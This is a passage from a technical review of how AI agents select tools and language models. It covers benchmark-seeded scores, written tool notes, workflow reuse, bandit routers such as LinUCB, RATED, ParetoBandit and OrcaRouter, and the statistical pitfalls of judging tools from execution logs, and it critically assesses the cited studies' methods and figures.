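| Text descriptions | GPT-4o | 72.2% |
| Stored records of past successes | Qwen3-14B | 68.1% |
| Benchmark scores | Qwen3-14B | 30.5% |
| Benchmark scores with updates | Qwen3-14B | 14.2% |

If one of four generators is right for each prompt, picking at random would be wrong 75% of the time. Text descriptions therefore gave the agent almost no useful information, even when a much stronger model read them. Benchmark scores reduced errors by far the most, and updating the scores roughly halved the errors that remained.

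The comparison lacks a simple baseline, an agent that always uses SD3. Because SD3 has the best starting scores on most dimensions, such an agent might have done nearly as well as one that matched tools to tasks. Without that baseline, it isn't clear how much of the drop to 30.5% came from the seven separate scores and how much from learning that one generator is usually the best.

A bigger problem is that Chen and colleagues never define a wrong choice. It could mean that the chosen tool failed to draw what the prompt described, or that another tool would have drawn a better picture. If the right tool is the one GPT-4o ranks first, then the updates train PerfGuard on rankings from the same model that scores its test. An error rate of 14.2% would also be surprisingly low under that definition, because SD3 and FLUX have similar scores, so which one draws the better picture on a single attempt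 should often depend on chance.

It is also unclear whether the updating and testing tasks were separate. The study of step sizes used the same set of prompts as the table above, and the error rate reached 14.2% at step 800. The benchmark has only 300 complex test prompts, so if each step was one comparison on one of them, PerfGuard would have used each prompt two or three times. Reusing prompts probably matters less here than in a system that stores individual examples, because four generators with seven scores each have only 28 numbers to adjust, too few to store 300 prompts. But PerfGuard could still have fitted the scores to the kinds of prompt in that set.

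Choosing the step size on the same prompts adds some luck to the result. Chen and colleagues tried three values. At 0.10 the errors fell slowly, and at 0.15 they fell quickly at first but later swung severely. They chose 0.13, which gave the lowest error rate, and reported the lowest point on its curve, 14.2%. It would be odd for a step only 15% larger to behave so differently, and they report no repeated runs that could show whether the difference was chance. With 300 prompts, the margin of error on 14.2% would be about four points, which is small next to the 16-point drop from updating. But the figure is still subject to the winner's curse, because it is the best point on the best of three curves.

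### Whose ranking counts as the actual one

PerfGuard treats GPT-4o's ranking as the tools' actual performance. No person ranks the pictures or uses them for a task. For generators, an update may therefore do little more than replace one automatic grader's ratings with another's. Huang and colleagues used rank correlation to measure how well their own graders and GPT-4V each agreed with people.

| Kind of prompt | Benchmark's grader | GPT-4V |
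|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Shape | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| Texture | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 2D position | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| Depth | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| Number | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Interactions | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Complex prompts | 0.39 | 0.59 |

On the complex prompts in PerfGuard's test, GPT-4V agreed with people more than the benchmark's grader did, so corrections from a similar judge could make the scores more accurate. On colour and texture, GPT-4V agreed with people less than the grader did, so updates on simple prompts could make good starting scores less accurate. GPT-4o is a newer model and compares pictures side by side instead of scoring each one, so it may agree with people more than GPT-4V did.

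For editors, GPT-4o is involved from start to finish. Their starting scores come from ImgEdit-Bench, which Ye, He and colleagues (2025) introduced in *ImgEdit*. The benchmark is built around nine common kinds of edit, and PerfGuard uses seven of them. GPT-4o drafted the benchmark's instructions, which people then filtered. Under the official protocol, GPT-4o also rates the edited pictures from 1 to 5 (*Visual Autoregressive Modeling for Instruction-Guided Image Editing*, 2025). If GPT-4o rates a style highly that customers dislike, both the starting scores and the corrections will favour editors with that style, and more comparisons won't correct this bias.

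The shop owner could avoid this circularity by choosing among the three pictures. The ranking would then come from someone who needs the result, but this would take time and cover far fewer requests.

### How much better the pictures were

Chen and colleagues also scored the final images with parts of PerfGuard switched off. The table gives scores from the original benchmark, where higher is better. The last row adds training for the planning model on pairs of good and bad subtasks that it proposed itself.

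| Version of PerfGuard | Colour | 2D position | Complex prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scores, updates or planner training | 0.824 | 0.560 | 0.433 |
| Benchmark scores | 0.852 | 0.592 | 0.441 |
| Benchmark scores and updates | 0.860 | 0.601 | 0.474 |
| Full system | 0.875 | 0.612 | 0.501 |

According to the paper's text, adding benchmark scores improved texture by 5.7%, but the table has no texture column, and 5.7% is the increase for position.

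Updating raised the colour and position scores by less than 0.01 each, and the score for complex prompts by 0.033, or about 7%. These gains are modest even though updating halved the number of wrong choices, probably because the second-best generator often draws nearly as good a picture. The share of wrong choices counts all mistakes equally, so the quality lost with each mistake matters more to a user.

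Most of PerfGuard's improvement over a single tool seems to come from its ability to plan a picture in stages, check the result and edit it. SD3 alone scores 0.320 for position, while a version of PerfGuard with these abilities but no benchmark scores, updates or planner training gets 0.560. That is a gain of about 0.24, compared with 0.03 from benchmark scores and 0.01 from updating.

All of these scores come from the benchmark family that supplied the starting scores. PerfGuard also did well on two other benchmarks. On Complex-Edit, which tests long editing instructions, it scored 8.84 out of 10 overall, ahead of the next-best system's 8.13. On OneIG-Bench, it led another agent, T2I-Copilot, by 0.350 to 0.318 on reasoning, but by only 0.834 to 0.821 on matching the prompt. In a small study of 15 non-experts, 11 preferred PerfGuard, 3 preferred T2I-Copilot and 1 preferred a third agent,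 GenArtist. These results make it more likely that the whole system is good, but none of these tests compared PerfGuard with and without updating.

Comparing outputs also requires extra runs. If each of the 800 steps was one comparison, reaching the lowest error rate took 2,400 pictures and 800 judgements by GPT-4o. A developer could limit the extra runs by comparing tools on one request in ten, which would raise the number of pictures by only 20%. Adjusting the scores would then take ten times as many requests, and a tool might change again before the scores reflected its previous change.

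### Written notes instead of scores

PerfGuard's seven fixed dimensions can't record everything a user might want to know about an image tool. If one of its generators were especially good at short pieces of lettering, for example, no score would show it. *ToolMem* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an agent written notes on what each tool does well or badly. After each rated example, a language model looks up related notes and adds to, corrects or merges them. When a new task arrives, the agent retrieves the most relevant notes and predicts a rating from 1 to 5 for each tool.

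Unlike in PerfGuard's experiment, they tested the notes on prompts that weren't used to build them (200 for building, 800 for testing), and they used a person's ratings as the correct answer for image tools. On pairs of tools that the person had rated differently, the agent predicted the higher-rated one 33% of the time with notes, 27% with raw examples and 9% with neither.

The agent could predict the same rating for both tools, and Xiao and colleagues counted such ties as wrong, so these figures can fall below the 50% expected from a coin toss and can't be compared with PerfGuard's error rates. The notes helped most when one tool was much stronger. They raised accuracy from 8% to 53% for DALL·E 3 against the much weaker Stable Diffusion 2.1, but only from 14% to 26% for DALL·E 3 against Midjourney. An agent choosing between two leading tools would still have little information to guide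 it.

PerfGuard's test of stored experience left 68.1% of choices wrong, but it stored only successes, while Xiao and colleagues' notes also record weaknesses. The result is therefore not strong evidence against this approach. Another option is to improve the tool descriptions that agents already read. In *OpaqueToolsBench* (2026), a language model analyses records of tool calls and their results, then rewrites each tool's description to explain when to use it. Written notes and descriptions can record surprising details, but a numerical score is easier to audit and to adjust by a known amount.

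### Promoting and demoting whole workflows

PerfGuard corrects scores for individual tools, but tools that score well separately can work badly together. In *Generalist Meets Specialists*, Kang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) instead keep a record for each whole workflow. Their agent uses 22 tools to answer questions about traffic images and video. For example, to check whether a car ran a red light, it may need to find the car, the signal and the stop line, then follow the car across several frames.

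Planning these steps from scratch is slow, so a method called Lightweight Adaptive Workflow Reuse (LAWR) saves sequences of tools that the agent can use again with a different car or signal. A saved workflow has one of four states:

- a candidate is new and unproven;
- advice has a promising record but isn't yet ready to run directly;
- an executable workflow can run without fresh planning;
- a suspended workflow is out of use.

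A use counts as positive if the run finishes, the agent makes at least 40% of the workflow's tool calls, and the average cost of the workflow's last three uses is less than 10% above the cost of planning from scratch. A candidate workflow becomes advice after at least two uses if 60% or more were positive, and one more positive use makes it executable. One bad use turns an executable workflow back into advice. After three bad uses in a row, LAWR may write a new version and suspend the old one.

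Demotion is deliberately faster than promotion, which makes sense when running a bad workflow is worse than planning again. But none of the three conditions tests whether the answer is correct. A workflow that follows the wrong car, finishes quickly and reports no violation will count as a success. When the agent runs an executable workflow directly, it follows the saved sequence, so the 40% condition adds little and the record depends mostly on completion and cost. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that this feedback may not reflect whether answers are correct.

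They tested LAWR on two sets of questions, starting each with an empty memory. Each update affected only later questions, so the agent never answered a question using a workflow it had learned from that question. PerfGuard's test would be easier to interpret if Chen and colleagues had described a similar separation.

| | Traffic-VQA | RoadSceneVQA |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that reused a workflow directly | 21.5% | 77.4% |
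| Input tokens per question without LAWR | 27,355 | 24,294 |
| Input tokens per question with LAWR | 24,189 | 11,634 |
| Answer quality without LAWR | 44.8% correct | 0.694 |
| Answer quality with LAWR | 45.7% correct | 0.694 |

Reusing workflows cut input tokens by 11.6% on Traffic-VQA and 52.1% on RoadSceneVQA without lowering average quality. The 0.9-point gain on Traffic-VQA comes from one run of each version, so it could be due to chance. Stable average quality also doesn't show that LAWR promoted the right workflows, since gains on some questions could offset losses on others. Reporting accuracy separately for the questions on which LAWR reused a workflow would help show whether it did.

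The token savings also appear to leave out the tokens used to maintain the memory. On Traffic-VQA, the stages that produce an answer use 24,036 input tokens, close to the reported total of 24,189, while updating the memory uses another 2,401 per question. Including those tokens would reduce the saving to about 3%. On RoadSceneVQA, the saving would still be about 45%, because many more questions could share the same workflows.

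LAWR doesn't change the ranking of individual tools. Each tool in Kang and colleagues' system has a preset performance number, which the agent's instructions describe as a rough prior, and the agent can't change it. If a tool gets worse, LAWR can demote workflows that fail or become too expensive, but the agent will still see the tool's old number when it plans a new workflow.

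## Simulation experiments: learning from each success and failure

PerfGuard corrects its scores by running three tools on the same subtask and comparing the pictures. Running one tool, recording whether it succeeded and updating only that tool's score takes less computation, but the agent then never learns how the other tools would have done. Bandit algorithms deal with this by sometimes choosing a tool that doesn't look best, to learn more about it.

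### How much a benchmark score should count

A developer can treat a benchmark score as the success rate of a chosen number of imaginary past runs and pool those runs with the real ones. If an editing tool scored 80% on the benchmark and then gets 15 of 30 real edits right, its estimated success rate is 62% when the score counts as 20 runs and 76% when it counts as 200.

The weight matters most when there is a good alternative. Suppose the first editor still succeeds only half the time, while a second editor would succeed 60% of the time. The first editor's estimate falls to 60% after 40 runs with a weight of 20, but after 400 runs with a weight of 200. Until then, using the first editor instead of the second loses an average of one successful edit every ten runs, so the agent loses about 40 successful edits with the heavier weight, compared with 4 with the lighter one.

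A very small weight has the opposite problem. If the score counts as only two runs, two early failures lower the estimate to 40%. An editor with a true success rate of 80% will fail its first two runs 4% of the time. An agent that always picks the tool with the highest estimate would then switch to the 60% editor and might never switch back, because a tool's estimate doesn't change while the tool is unused.

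### LinUCB: an estimate plus a bonus for uncertainty

LinUCB, an algorithm that researchers first used in 2010 to recommend news articles, avoids this trap by giving little-used tools a bonus. It describes each task by a list of numbers, *x*, and keeps a list of weights, *θ*, for each tool. The tool's score for the task is

*θ·x* + *α*√(*x*ᵀ*A*⁻¹*x*).

The first part multiplies each number in *x* by its weight and adds up the results, which gives the tool's expected success on the task. The second part is the bonus, which is large for unfamiliar kinds of task and shrinks as the tool does more of them. The matrix *A* records which kinds the tool has done. The constant *α* sets how much the agent explores. After each run, LinUCB adds *xx*ᵀ to *A* and adds *x* times the result (1 for success, 0 for failure) to a running total, *b*. The weights are then *θ* = *A*⁻¹*b*.

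This becomes simple counting if every task is one of two kinds, such as colour edits and layout edits. If the matrix *A* starts as the identity, a tool with *s* successes in *n* colour edits has an estimate of *s*/(*n* + 1) for colour edits and a bonus of *α*/√(*n* + 1). Take *α* = 0.5, and suppose editor A has succeeded in 8 of 9 colour edits and editor B in 3 of 3. Editor A scores 0.80 + 0.16 = 0.96 and editor B scores 0.75 + 0.25 = 1.00, so the agent tries editor B. If editor B fails, its score drops to 0.60 + 0.22 = 0.82 and the agent goes back to editor A.

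In practice, *x* usually comes from an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text so that similar texts get similar numbers. A success on one request then raises the tool's estimate for similar requests, even ones nobody has made before. A benchmark can provide the starting values of *A* and *b*, which serve the same purpose as the 20 imaginary runs.

### Forgetting old results

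Basic LinUCB gives a result from last year as much weight as one from this morning. If a tool with 180 successes in 200 runs broke completely, its recorded success rate would still be 60% after 100 failures in a row.

Discounting solves this by multiplying the tool's *A* and *b* by a factor below 1 before adding each new result. With a factor of 0.95, the latest result has a weight of 1, the one before it 0.95, and the one 14 runs back about a half. The weights add up to 1 / (1 − 0.95) = 20, so the agent's estimate is based on the equivalent of about 20 of the tool's own runs. Eight failures would now lower the broken tool's estimate from 90% to below 60%. The benchmark score's weight shrinks in the same way, to a tenth of its starting value after 45 runs.

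A short memory makes the estimates noisier. For a tool that always succeeds 80% of the time, the estimated success rate would typically be about six points too high or too low, no matter how long the agent used the tool. A factor of 0.95 is therefore suitable for detecting breakdowns, but not for choosing between two tools whose success rates differ by a few points.

### RATED: avoiding broken tools

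*RATED* (Chen and Liao, 2026) uses discounted LinUCB to choose among 5,172 tools from four platforms for building agents. For each request, it uses embeddings to find the ten tools whose descriptions match best. It ranks these by a weighted sum of the match (75%), the LinUCB score (15%) and a fixed rating of the tool's catalogue entry (10%). The fixed rating is based on factors such as documentation quality and involves no testing of the tool. RATED then runs the top tool, records a success or an error, and updates that tool's record with a discount factor of 0.95.

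Although LinUCB has only 15% of the weight, it can still change which tool is chosen. If a tool's LinUCB score falls from 1 to 0, its total falls by 0.15, which cancels a 0.2 lead in its description-match score.

Chen and Liao tested RATED on their own benchmark, EcoAgent, which includes 6,379 real user queries matched to suitable tools. To simulate an outage, they ranked these tools by how often the queries needed them, skipped the top 10%, and broke the next 20% or 30% for the rest of the run. The table shows what each method chose in the 3,000 steps after the outage began, with 30% of the tools broken. The last column is 100% minus the other two.

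| Method | Right tool, working | Broken tool | Wrong tool, working |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolLLM retriever | 10.5% | 86.2% | 3.3% |
| Ada-002 embeddings | 11.1% | 88.8% | 0.1% |
| RATED without feedback | 78.7% | 19.4% | 1.9% |
| RATED | 82.1% | 2.9% | 15.0% |
| Drop a tool after one failure | 80.2% | 1.9% | 17.9% |
| Try up to three tools | 82.9% | 19.1% | – |

Feedback cut RATED's choices of broken tools by 16.5 points, but raised its correct choices by only 3.4. In most of the remaining cases, RATED seems to have moved to a working tool that wasn't the right one for the request. Some of these substitutes may have done the job, since many of the tools are similar, but EcoAgent counts them all as wrong.

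Comparing RATED with its own ranking method without feedback is more informative than the much larger gap between RATED and the ToolLLM retriever or Ada-002, an OpenAI embedding model. Ada-002's poor performance in the simulation is hard to reconcile with its offline results. On the real queries, it had a higher mean reciprocal rank than RATED (0.670 to 0.618), a measure that gives 1 point when the right tool is first, a half when it is second, and so on. RATED put the right tool first more often, 51.6% of the time to 43.0%. In the simulation, the right tool was working in at least 82.9% of the steps, since one method succeeded that often, so Ada-002 must have chosen a tool that was both wrong and broken in over 70% of the steps. Chen and Liao don't explain why this is higher than the 57% of offline queries for which its first choice was wrong.

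Trying another tool after an error, with no memory, succeeded slightly more often than RATED, but the difference of 0.8 points could easily be chance. Chen and Liao say this method did not recover from the outage, defining recovery as reaching 80% of its earlier peak. But 82.9% is more than 80% of any possible peak, so it must have recovered by that definition. Trying another tool is a good choice when errors appear quickly and do little harm. It is worse when each failure means a long timeout, or when a failed call may already have sent an email or charged a card. An agent could also use RATED to order the tools and try another if the first one fails, but Chen and Liao did not test this.

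Dropping a tool for good after one failure led to the fewest broken choices, partly because the simulated tools never recovered. Real outages often end within hours, so this rule would discard tools that work again. RATED might also be slow to return to a repaired tool. It discounts only the record of the tool it has just run, so an unused tool's bad record doesn't improve and its bonus doesn't grow. RATED would try the tool again only if the tool's description matched a request much better than the alternatives did, or if the alternatives failed too. Testing this would require a simulation in which some tools recover.

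RATED also learns only from errors and timeouts, so it would record a picture with the wrong number of cups as a success.

### ParetoBandit: quality, price and starting weights

ParetoBandit, which Taberner-Miller designed for choosing between language models, learns from a quality score instead. The tests used Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Large and Gemini-2.5-Pro. Before the tests, all three answered every prompt from nine benchmarks, and another model, DeepSeek-R1, graded the answers from 0 to 1. During a test, ParetoBandit chose a model for each of 1,824 prompts and received only that model's grade. Gemini's grades averaged 0.932, Mistral's 0.923 and Llama's 0.793. A request to Gemini cost about 1.5 cents, roughly 28 times as much as one to Mistral and 500 times as much as one to Llama.

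ParetoBandit applies a discount factor of 0.997 at every request, including those that go to other models, so its memory is about 333 requests in total rather than 333 runs of each model. It also raises a model's bonus the longer the model goes unused, so that a repaired model can be selected again. RATED has no mechanism for this.

ParetoBandit controls spending by subtracting a price penalty from each model's score. The user sets a ceiling on the average cost per request. The penalty rises a little with each request while recent spending is above the ceiling and falls while it is below. In periods when the ceiling limited the choice of models, average spending exceeded it by at most about 4%. When Taberner-Miller switched off the spending control but kept the forgetting, spending reached 5.5 times the ceiling. Forgetting makes the agent's estimates less certain for models it rarely uses,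 so it tries them again, which is expensive if one of them is Gemini.

Taberner-Miller then simulated a silent fault like those providers have reported in real services. After 608 prompts, Mistral's grades dropped to 0.75 while its price stayed the same, and after another 608 they returned to normal. With a medium budget, ParetoBandit cut Mistral's share of requests from 71% to 50% during the fault. This was the right direction, but the response looks slow because Mistral was now worse on average than Llama and cost 18 times as much. In the 608 prompts after the repair, ParetoBandit raised Mistral's share only to 54%. Average quality in that period was 0.863, compared with 0.885 for the same prompts before the fault.

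ParetoBandit handled a new model more easily. Taberner-Miller added Gemini-2.5-Flash without any starting information and sent it 20 prompts regardless of its score. In the test where the new model was good and cheap, ParetoBandit adopted it in all 80 trials, within about 142 steps. In the test where it was bad, ParetoBandit rejected it every time.

The most useful experiment for anyone starting from a benchmark varied the weight of the starting information. Taberner-Miller fitted the starting estimates to earlier graded prompts and gave them the weight of 10, 100 or 1,000 runs. One version used deliberately wrong estimates, made by swapping the grades of Llama and Gemini. The table shows the regret, the total quality lost compared with choosing the best model for every prompt. With no starting information, the median regret was 78.2.

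| Starting information | Weight 10 | Weight 100 | Weight 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representative prompts | 65.2 | 61.9 | 55.5 |
| Grades of best and worst models swapped | 78.2 | 89.9 | 106.9 |

A weight of 10 gave more than half the benefit of a weight of 1,000 when the information was right, and did no harm when it was wrong. Raising the weight from 10 to 1,000 reduced regret by 9.7 when the information was right and increased it by 28.7 when the information was wrong. On these figures, the heavier weight lowers expected regret only if the chance of a reversed ranking is below about one in four.

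Starting information helped even when it was narrow. Estimates from mathematics questions alone, on which all three models do well, lowered regret to between 60.9 and 66.7. Starting information also made the results much more consistent across trials. However, these estimates came from the same benchmarks and judge as the test, so they probably matched it better than a public leaderboard would match a user's own work. The version without starting information also explored more, which may explain part of the difference.

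### OrcaRouter: learning before use or during it

*OrcaRouter* (Bao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses LinUCB to choose among ten language models, describing each request with 424 numbers. It first learns from a set of prompts that all ten models have answered. It can then run in a frozen mode, which keeps its estimates fixed and never explores, or in a mode that continues to explore and updates its estimates for each model after using it.

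Bao and colleagues tested several versions on RouterArena, a benchmark of 8,400 queries that combines accuracy and cost in one score.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Always use DeepSeek-chat | 70.31 |
| Basic LinUCB, seeing one model's result per prompt | 69.81 |
| LinUCB that tries every model a set number of times first | 70.74 |
| OrcaRouter as submitted, frozen | 72.08 |
| Fitted to all ten models' results on RouterArena itself | 74.05 |
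| Best possible choice for every query | 80.72 |

The versions that started from scratch and received one result per prompt did about as well as always using the same cheap model. They had to learn 424 weights for each of ten models from only 5,000 practice prompts, which came from a different benchmark. The version that received every model's results did much better, but it had also practised on the test queries, so we can't tell from the table how much of the improvement came from the fuller feedback.

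OrcaRouter came second on the public leaderboard in May 2026. Bao and colleagues submitted it in the frozen mode, so the ranking is good evidence for its initial training but not for learning during use. The ranking also doesn't show the trade-off between accuracy and cost. OrcaRouter answered 75.5% of the queries correctly at $1.00 per thousand, while DeepSeek-chat alone answered 70.3% at $0.10. Each extra correct answer therefore cost about 1.7 cents, and whether that is worth paying depends on the job.

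OrcaRouter also often chose between models with nearly equal scores. On RouterArena, it picked a different model 16.7% of the time when a query was reworded without changing its meaning. Bao and colleagues reduced this to 2.4% by using the model with the better average whenever the top two scores were almost equal. This lowered the overall score by 0.86 points, which a developer who needs predictable behaviour might well accept.

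### What theory guarantees

Mathematical results about bandits usually give an upper bound on regret. A good algorithm's regret grows more slowly than the number of tasks, so its average regret per task shrinks towards zero as the agent completes more of them.

Most of these results assume that the agent finds out how every run went. In real use, someone has to judge the output, and often nobody does. Wei, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback*, studied an agent that handles *T* tasks but can have only *m* of the results judged. With *K* tools and *d* numbers to describe each task, they proved that the regret of their algorithm grows no faster than

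*dT*√(*K*/*m*),

leaving out constants and logarithms. To halve this limit, the agent needs four times as many judgements. If it can afford to have only 1% of the results judged, the limit is ten times as high as with full feedback. A cleverer algorithm can't escape this pattern entirely. Wei and colleagues also proved that even if each judgement covers every tool's answer, some problems force any algorithm to have regret that shrinks only with the square root of *m*.

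It matters which results are judged. One algorithm selects, from a tool's past tasks, the one whose judgement would most reduce its uncertainty. Its developers compared this with judging the latest answer in a simulation with 60,000 prompts and six language models.

| Answers judged | Regret, judging the latest | Regret, judging the most informative |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3,790 | 3,583 |
| 5,000 | 3,021 | 2,296 |
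| 20,000 | 2,091 | 1,568 |

Judging all six models' answers to 1,000 prompts took 6,000 judgements and brought the regret down to 673, less than half the regret with 20,000 judgements of single answers. Comparing several tools on a small share of tasks, as PerfGuard does, may therefore be a better use of a limited judging budget. It requires running the other tools on those tasks, which costs extra and may be impossible if a tool takes real actions such as placing orders.

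These guarantees assume that a tool's expected success is a weighted sum of the numbers in *x* and that the weights never change, so they don't apply to a tool that its provider updates halfway through.

New tools are a separate difficulty. Li and Li (2025), in *Near-Optimal Online Deployment and Routing for Streaming LLMs*, considered a company that can run only *M* models at once and can swap them only at *K* fixed times, while *N* models appear over *T* requests. The regret of their algorithm is at most about

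√(*MKT*) + *NT*/(*MK*).

The first part of the regret comes from learning which of the running models to use, and the second from missing good new models because there was no free place to try them. Doubling the number of swap times halves the second part but raises the first by about 41%. When the number of swap times best balances the two parts, regret grows in proportion to *T* to the power of two-thirds. Halving the average loss per request then takes eight times as many requests, compared with four times as many for a fixed set of models with full feedback.

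Li and Li proved that no algorithm can do better in the worst case, even if it can run every model and swap them at any time. Their proof uses a market in which a slightly better model keeps arriving just before the agent can identify the current best. Real releases may be easier to handle if they bring large improvements, which take fewer runs to detect. In a replay of 36,497 benchmark queries, with a new model available after every 5,000, their algorithm soon found nearly the same set of models as one given all the averages in advance.

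Other guarantees cover limits on money and time. In *Online LLM Selection via Constrained Bandits with Time-Varying Demand*, Huang, Liu and Xu (2026) proved that an agent can stay within a fixed budget while both its regret and the amount by which it misses a target for fast answers grow more slowly than the number of rounds. They tested their algorithm on artificial workloads.

### From replayed results to live traffic

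The experiments with ParetoBandit, OrcaRouter and limited feedback all replayed stored results. The researchers already had every model's answers and grades, and looked up those of the model the algorithm chose. This makes it easy to repeat a test many times and calculate the regret exactly. But in a replay, grades arrive immediately for every request that needs one, and the models change only when the researcher decides. Taberner-Miller names the lack of a live test as a limitation, and expects real feedback to arrive late and for only some requests.

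In *Pathwise-Budgeted LLM Routing*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2026) came closer to real use by making live calls to models, though on benchmark tasks. They designed a bandit algorithm for users whose service stops once their budget runs out. Users can't know the length of a model's answer in advance, and one very long answer can use up the money for all the remaining tasks. The algorithm therefore weighs each model's chance of success against a cost estimate near the top of the likely range. It can also retry a failed task.

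The bandit solved 682 programming problems for $0.81. AutoRouter, OpenRouter's commercial product for choosing models automatically, solved 623 for $22.86. The cost per solved problem was about 0.1 cents for the bandit and 3.7 cents for AutoRouter, a difference too large to be explained by chance. But the $0.81 covers only the test phase, while the AutoRouter figure covers its complete run. The bandit also learned from a program that checked every answer, which few users have for their everyday requests.

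Tests with real users have given weaker results. *Learning to Prompt* (2026) reports a live trial in high-school tutoring, where a bandit algorithm chose between teaching prompts rather than tools. The algorithm's exercise conversion rate, a measure of student engagement, was 20.8%, compared with 19.6% for a fixed prompt. If the two approaches were equally effective, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about three-quarters of the time. The conversion rate was also higher when the algorithm was exploring (28.1%) than when it used the prompt it rated best (19.1%), whereas a well-trained bandit should produce the opposite result. The exploring group was small, so this difference could also be due to chance.

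*CascadeRec* (2026) describes a system that decides which requests in a content recommendation service need a more expensive processing stage. In an A/B test lasting over a month, the system cut the cost of running the models by about 10% with no sign of lower quality, though the quality results were still incomplete. The new version also included other changes, so the saving can't be attributed entirely to better decisions about which requests need the extra stage.

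The largest live system among these, OpenRouter's, uses a set of rules rather than a bandit. OpenRouter passes each request to one of several companies that host the same model, and these hosts can differ in quality. Oliva (2026) explains in *Auto Exacto* that OpenRouter has reordered the hosts about every five minutes since March 2026, using their speed, benchmark scores and the share of their tool calls that contain errors. Hosts that do unusually badly for a given model go to the back of the queue, and hosts with too little data go in the middle.

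After the change, the share of requests with tool-call errors fell from about 8% to close to 1% for GLM-5 and GLM-4.7, and from 5.6% to 3.5% for gpt-oss-120b. Errors fell by only 16% for DeepSeek V3.2, but its score on a customer-service benchmark rose from 69% to 74%. Oliva compared only about two days of the new system with the earlier period, without random assignment, so other changes at the hosts could have contributed. Errors are also almost certain to fall somewhat when the system avoids hosts because of their errors. The higher benchmark score is better evidence that the work itself improved, although the system also uses benchmark scores to help order the hosts.

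An error here means the model called a tool that doesn't exist or gave a tool badly formed input. A correctly formed call that books the wrong flight counts as a success. According to OpenRouter's *Auto Exacto* documentation, the benchmark scores are averages over 32 days, so they change slowly. If a fault lowered a host's results by 20 points for five days, and the tests were evenly spaced, the host's average would fall by about three points. OpenRouter therefore has to use the error rates from live requests to detect short faults.

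OpenRouter runs these benchmarks on every host of the models it covers, including the lowest-ranked ones. A repaired host can therefore show that it has improved without waiting for an agent to choose it, which solves the problem that RATED's simulation left untested. Scheduled tests cost money, but no user's job depends on the results. Reordering can also move a user's requests to a new host, which then has to process the earlier part of the conversation again because only the old host stored it. OpenRouter advises users who depend on this storage to consider turning the reordering off.

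## What execution data can and cannot show

OpenRouter ranks hosts partly by the share of their live tool calls that contain errors. The ranking is fair only if the hosts receive similar requests, since a host that gets harder requests will probably make more errors. A benchmark avoids this problem by giving every tool the same tasks. With execution data, it is also harder to tell which tool caused a failure, judge whether a run succeeded, collect enough runs before a tool changes, and let outsiders check the result.

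### Unequal tasks

Suppose tool A does mostly hard tasks and tool B mostly easy ones.

| Tool | Hard tasks | Easy tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 54 of 90 (60%) | 9 of 10 (90%) | 63 of 100 (63%) |
| B | 5 of 10 (50%) | 72 of 90 (80%) | 77 of 100 (77%) |

A is ten points better on both kinds of task, but B's total is 14 points higher because most of its tasks were easy. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship in a whole population reverses within its subgroups. *Finding Non-Redundant Simpson's Paradox from Multidimensional Data* (2025) also describes a variant in which a difference appears in the total but not in any subgroup. For example, if both tools succeeded on 60% of hard tasks and 90% of easy ones, the same division of work would give A a total of 63% and B a total of 87%.

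The simplest remedy is stratification: comparing the tools on each kind of task separately, then combining the results with the same mix for both. If hard and easy tasks count equally, A scores 75% and B 65%. But A did only ten easy tasks and B only ten hard ones, so the ten-point difference has a standard error of about ten points, which is too large to be confident that A is better.

The mix of tasks matters in real data too. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) covers 7,156 pull requests from five agents. Projects accepted 84% of routine chores but only 55% of performance improvements. Overall, they accepted 77.9% of Codex's pull requests and 61.6% of Devin's, but among pull requests that added or changed tests, Devin led by 64.7% to 59.6%. In comparisons of two agents on one type of task, only 6 of 64 differences were statistically significant after correction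 for multiple comparisons. Five of the six were for bug fixes, where projects accepted 83.0% of Codex's changes and 45.6% of Devin's. The data therefore support choosing Codex over Devin for bug fixes much more strongly than they support a general ranking.

Separating the data by agent may not be enough. *Beyond Simpson's Paradox* (2026) compared agents' pull requests that credit a co-author with those that don't. The merge rate for co-authored pull requests was 26.0 percentage points lower overall, but 41.2 points higher among Copilot's pull requests and 33.5 points higher among Devin's. The reversal came mostly from Codex, which made 64.9% of the pull requests, had a high merge rate and rarely credited a co-author. In a similar analysis, *Reliable Mining of Heterogeneous AI Coding-Agent Data* (2026) found that leaving out Codex changed the overall gap from −21.8 to +23.7 points. But when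 *Beyond Simpson's Paradox* also controlled for the repository and the structure of the pull request, no agent showed a clear effect, so the gaps found by separating the agents were probably misleading too.

Sometimes the data can't support a further breakdown. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) reports that most repositories received pull requests from only one agent. If an agent works only in projects with lenient reviewers, its record can't show how much of its success comes from skill and how much from leniency. Statistical adjustments like the one in CodeReviewBench have the same limit because they correct only for measured factors.

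A benchmark's mix of tasks may not match the user's, but the user can combine benchmark results with records of use. The records show how many tasks of each kind the user has, and the benchmark can estimate each tool's success rate on each kind by giving every tool the same tasks.

### Choices that the log doesn't cover

Stratification becomes impractical when tasks differ in many ways, because most groups will contain only a few runs. Inverse-probability weighting instead weights each run by the inverse of the probability that its task would go to the tool that ran it. Suppose a router sends each hard task to A with 90% probability and each easy task with 10%. Each of A's easy runs then counts as 1/0.1 = 10 easy tasks, and each of its hard runs counts as 1/0.9, or about 1.11, hard tasks. A's 9 easy successes count as 90 and its 54 hard successes as 60, for a total of 150 successes on all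 200 tasks, or 75%. The same calculation gives 65% for B, so both results match those from stratification.

This works best if the router records the probabilities when it makes each choice. Large weights also make the estimate noisier. Before trusting the estimate, an evaluator can calculate the effective sample size, which is the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights. For A's 100 runs, it is only 36. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) found a correlation of −0.41 between effective sample size and actual error across 540 test settings, so a small value is a useful but very imprecise warning.

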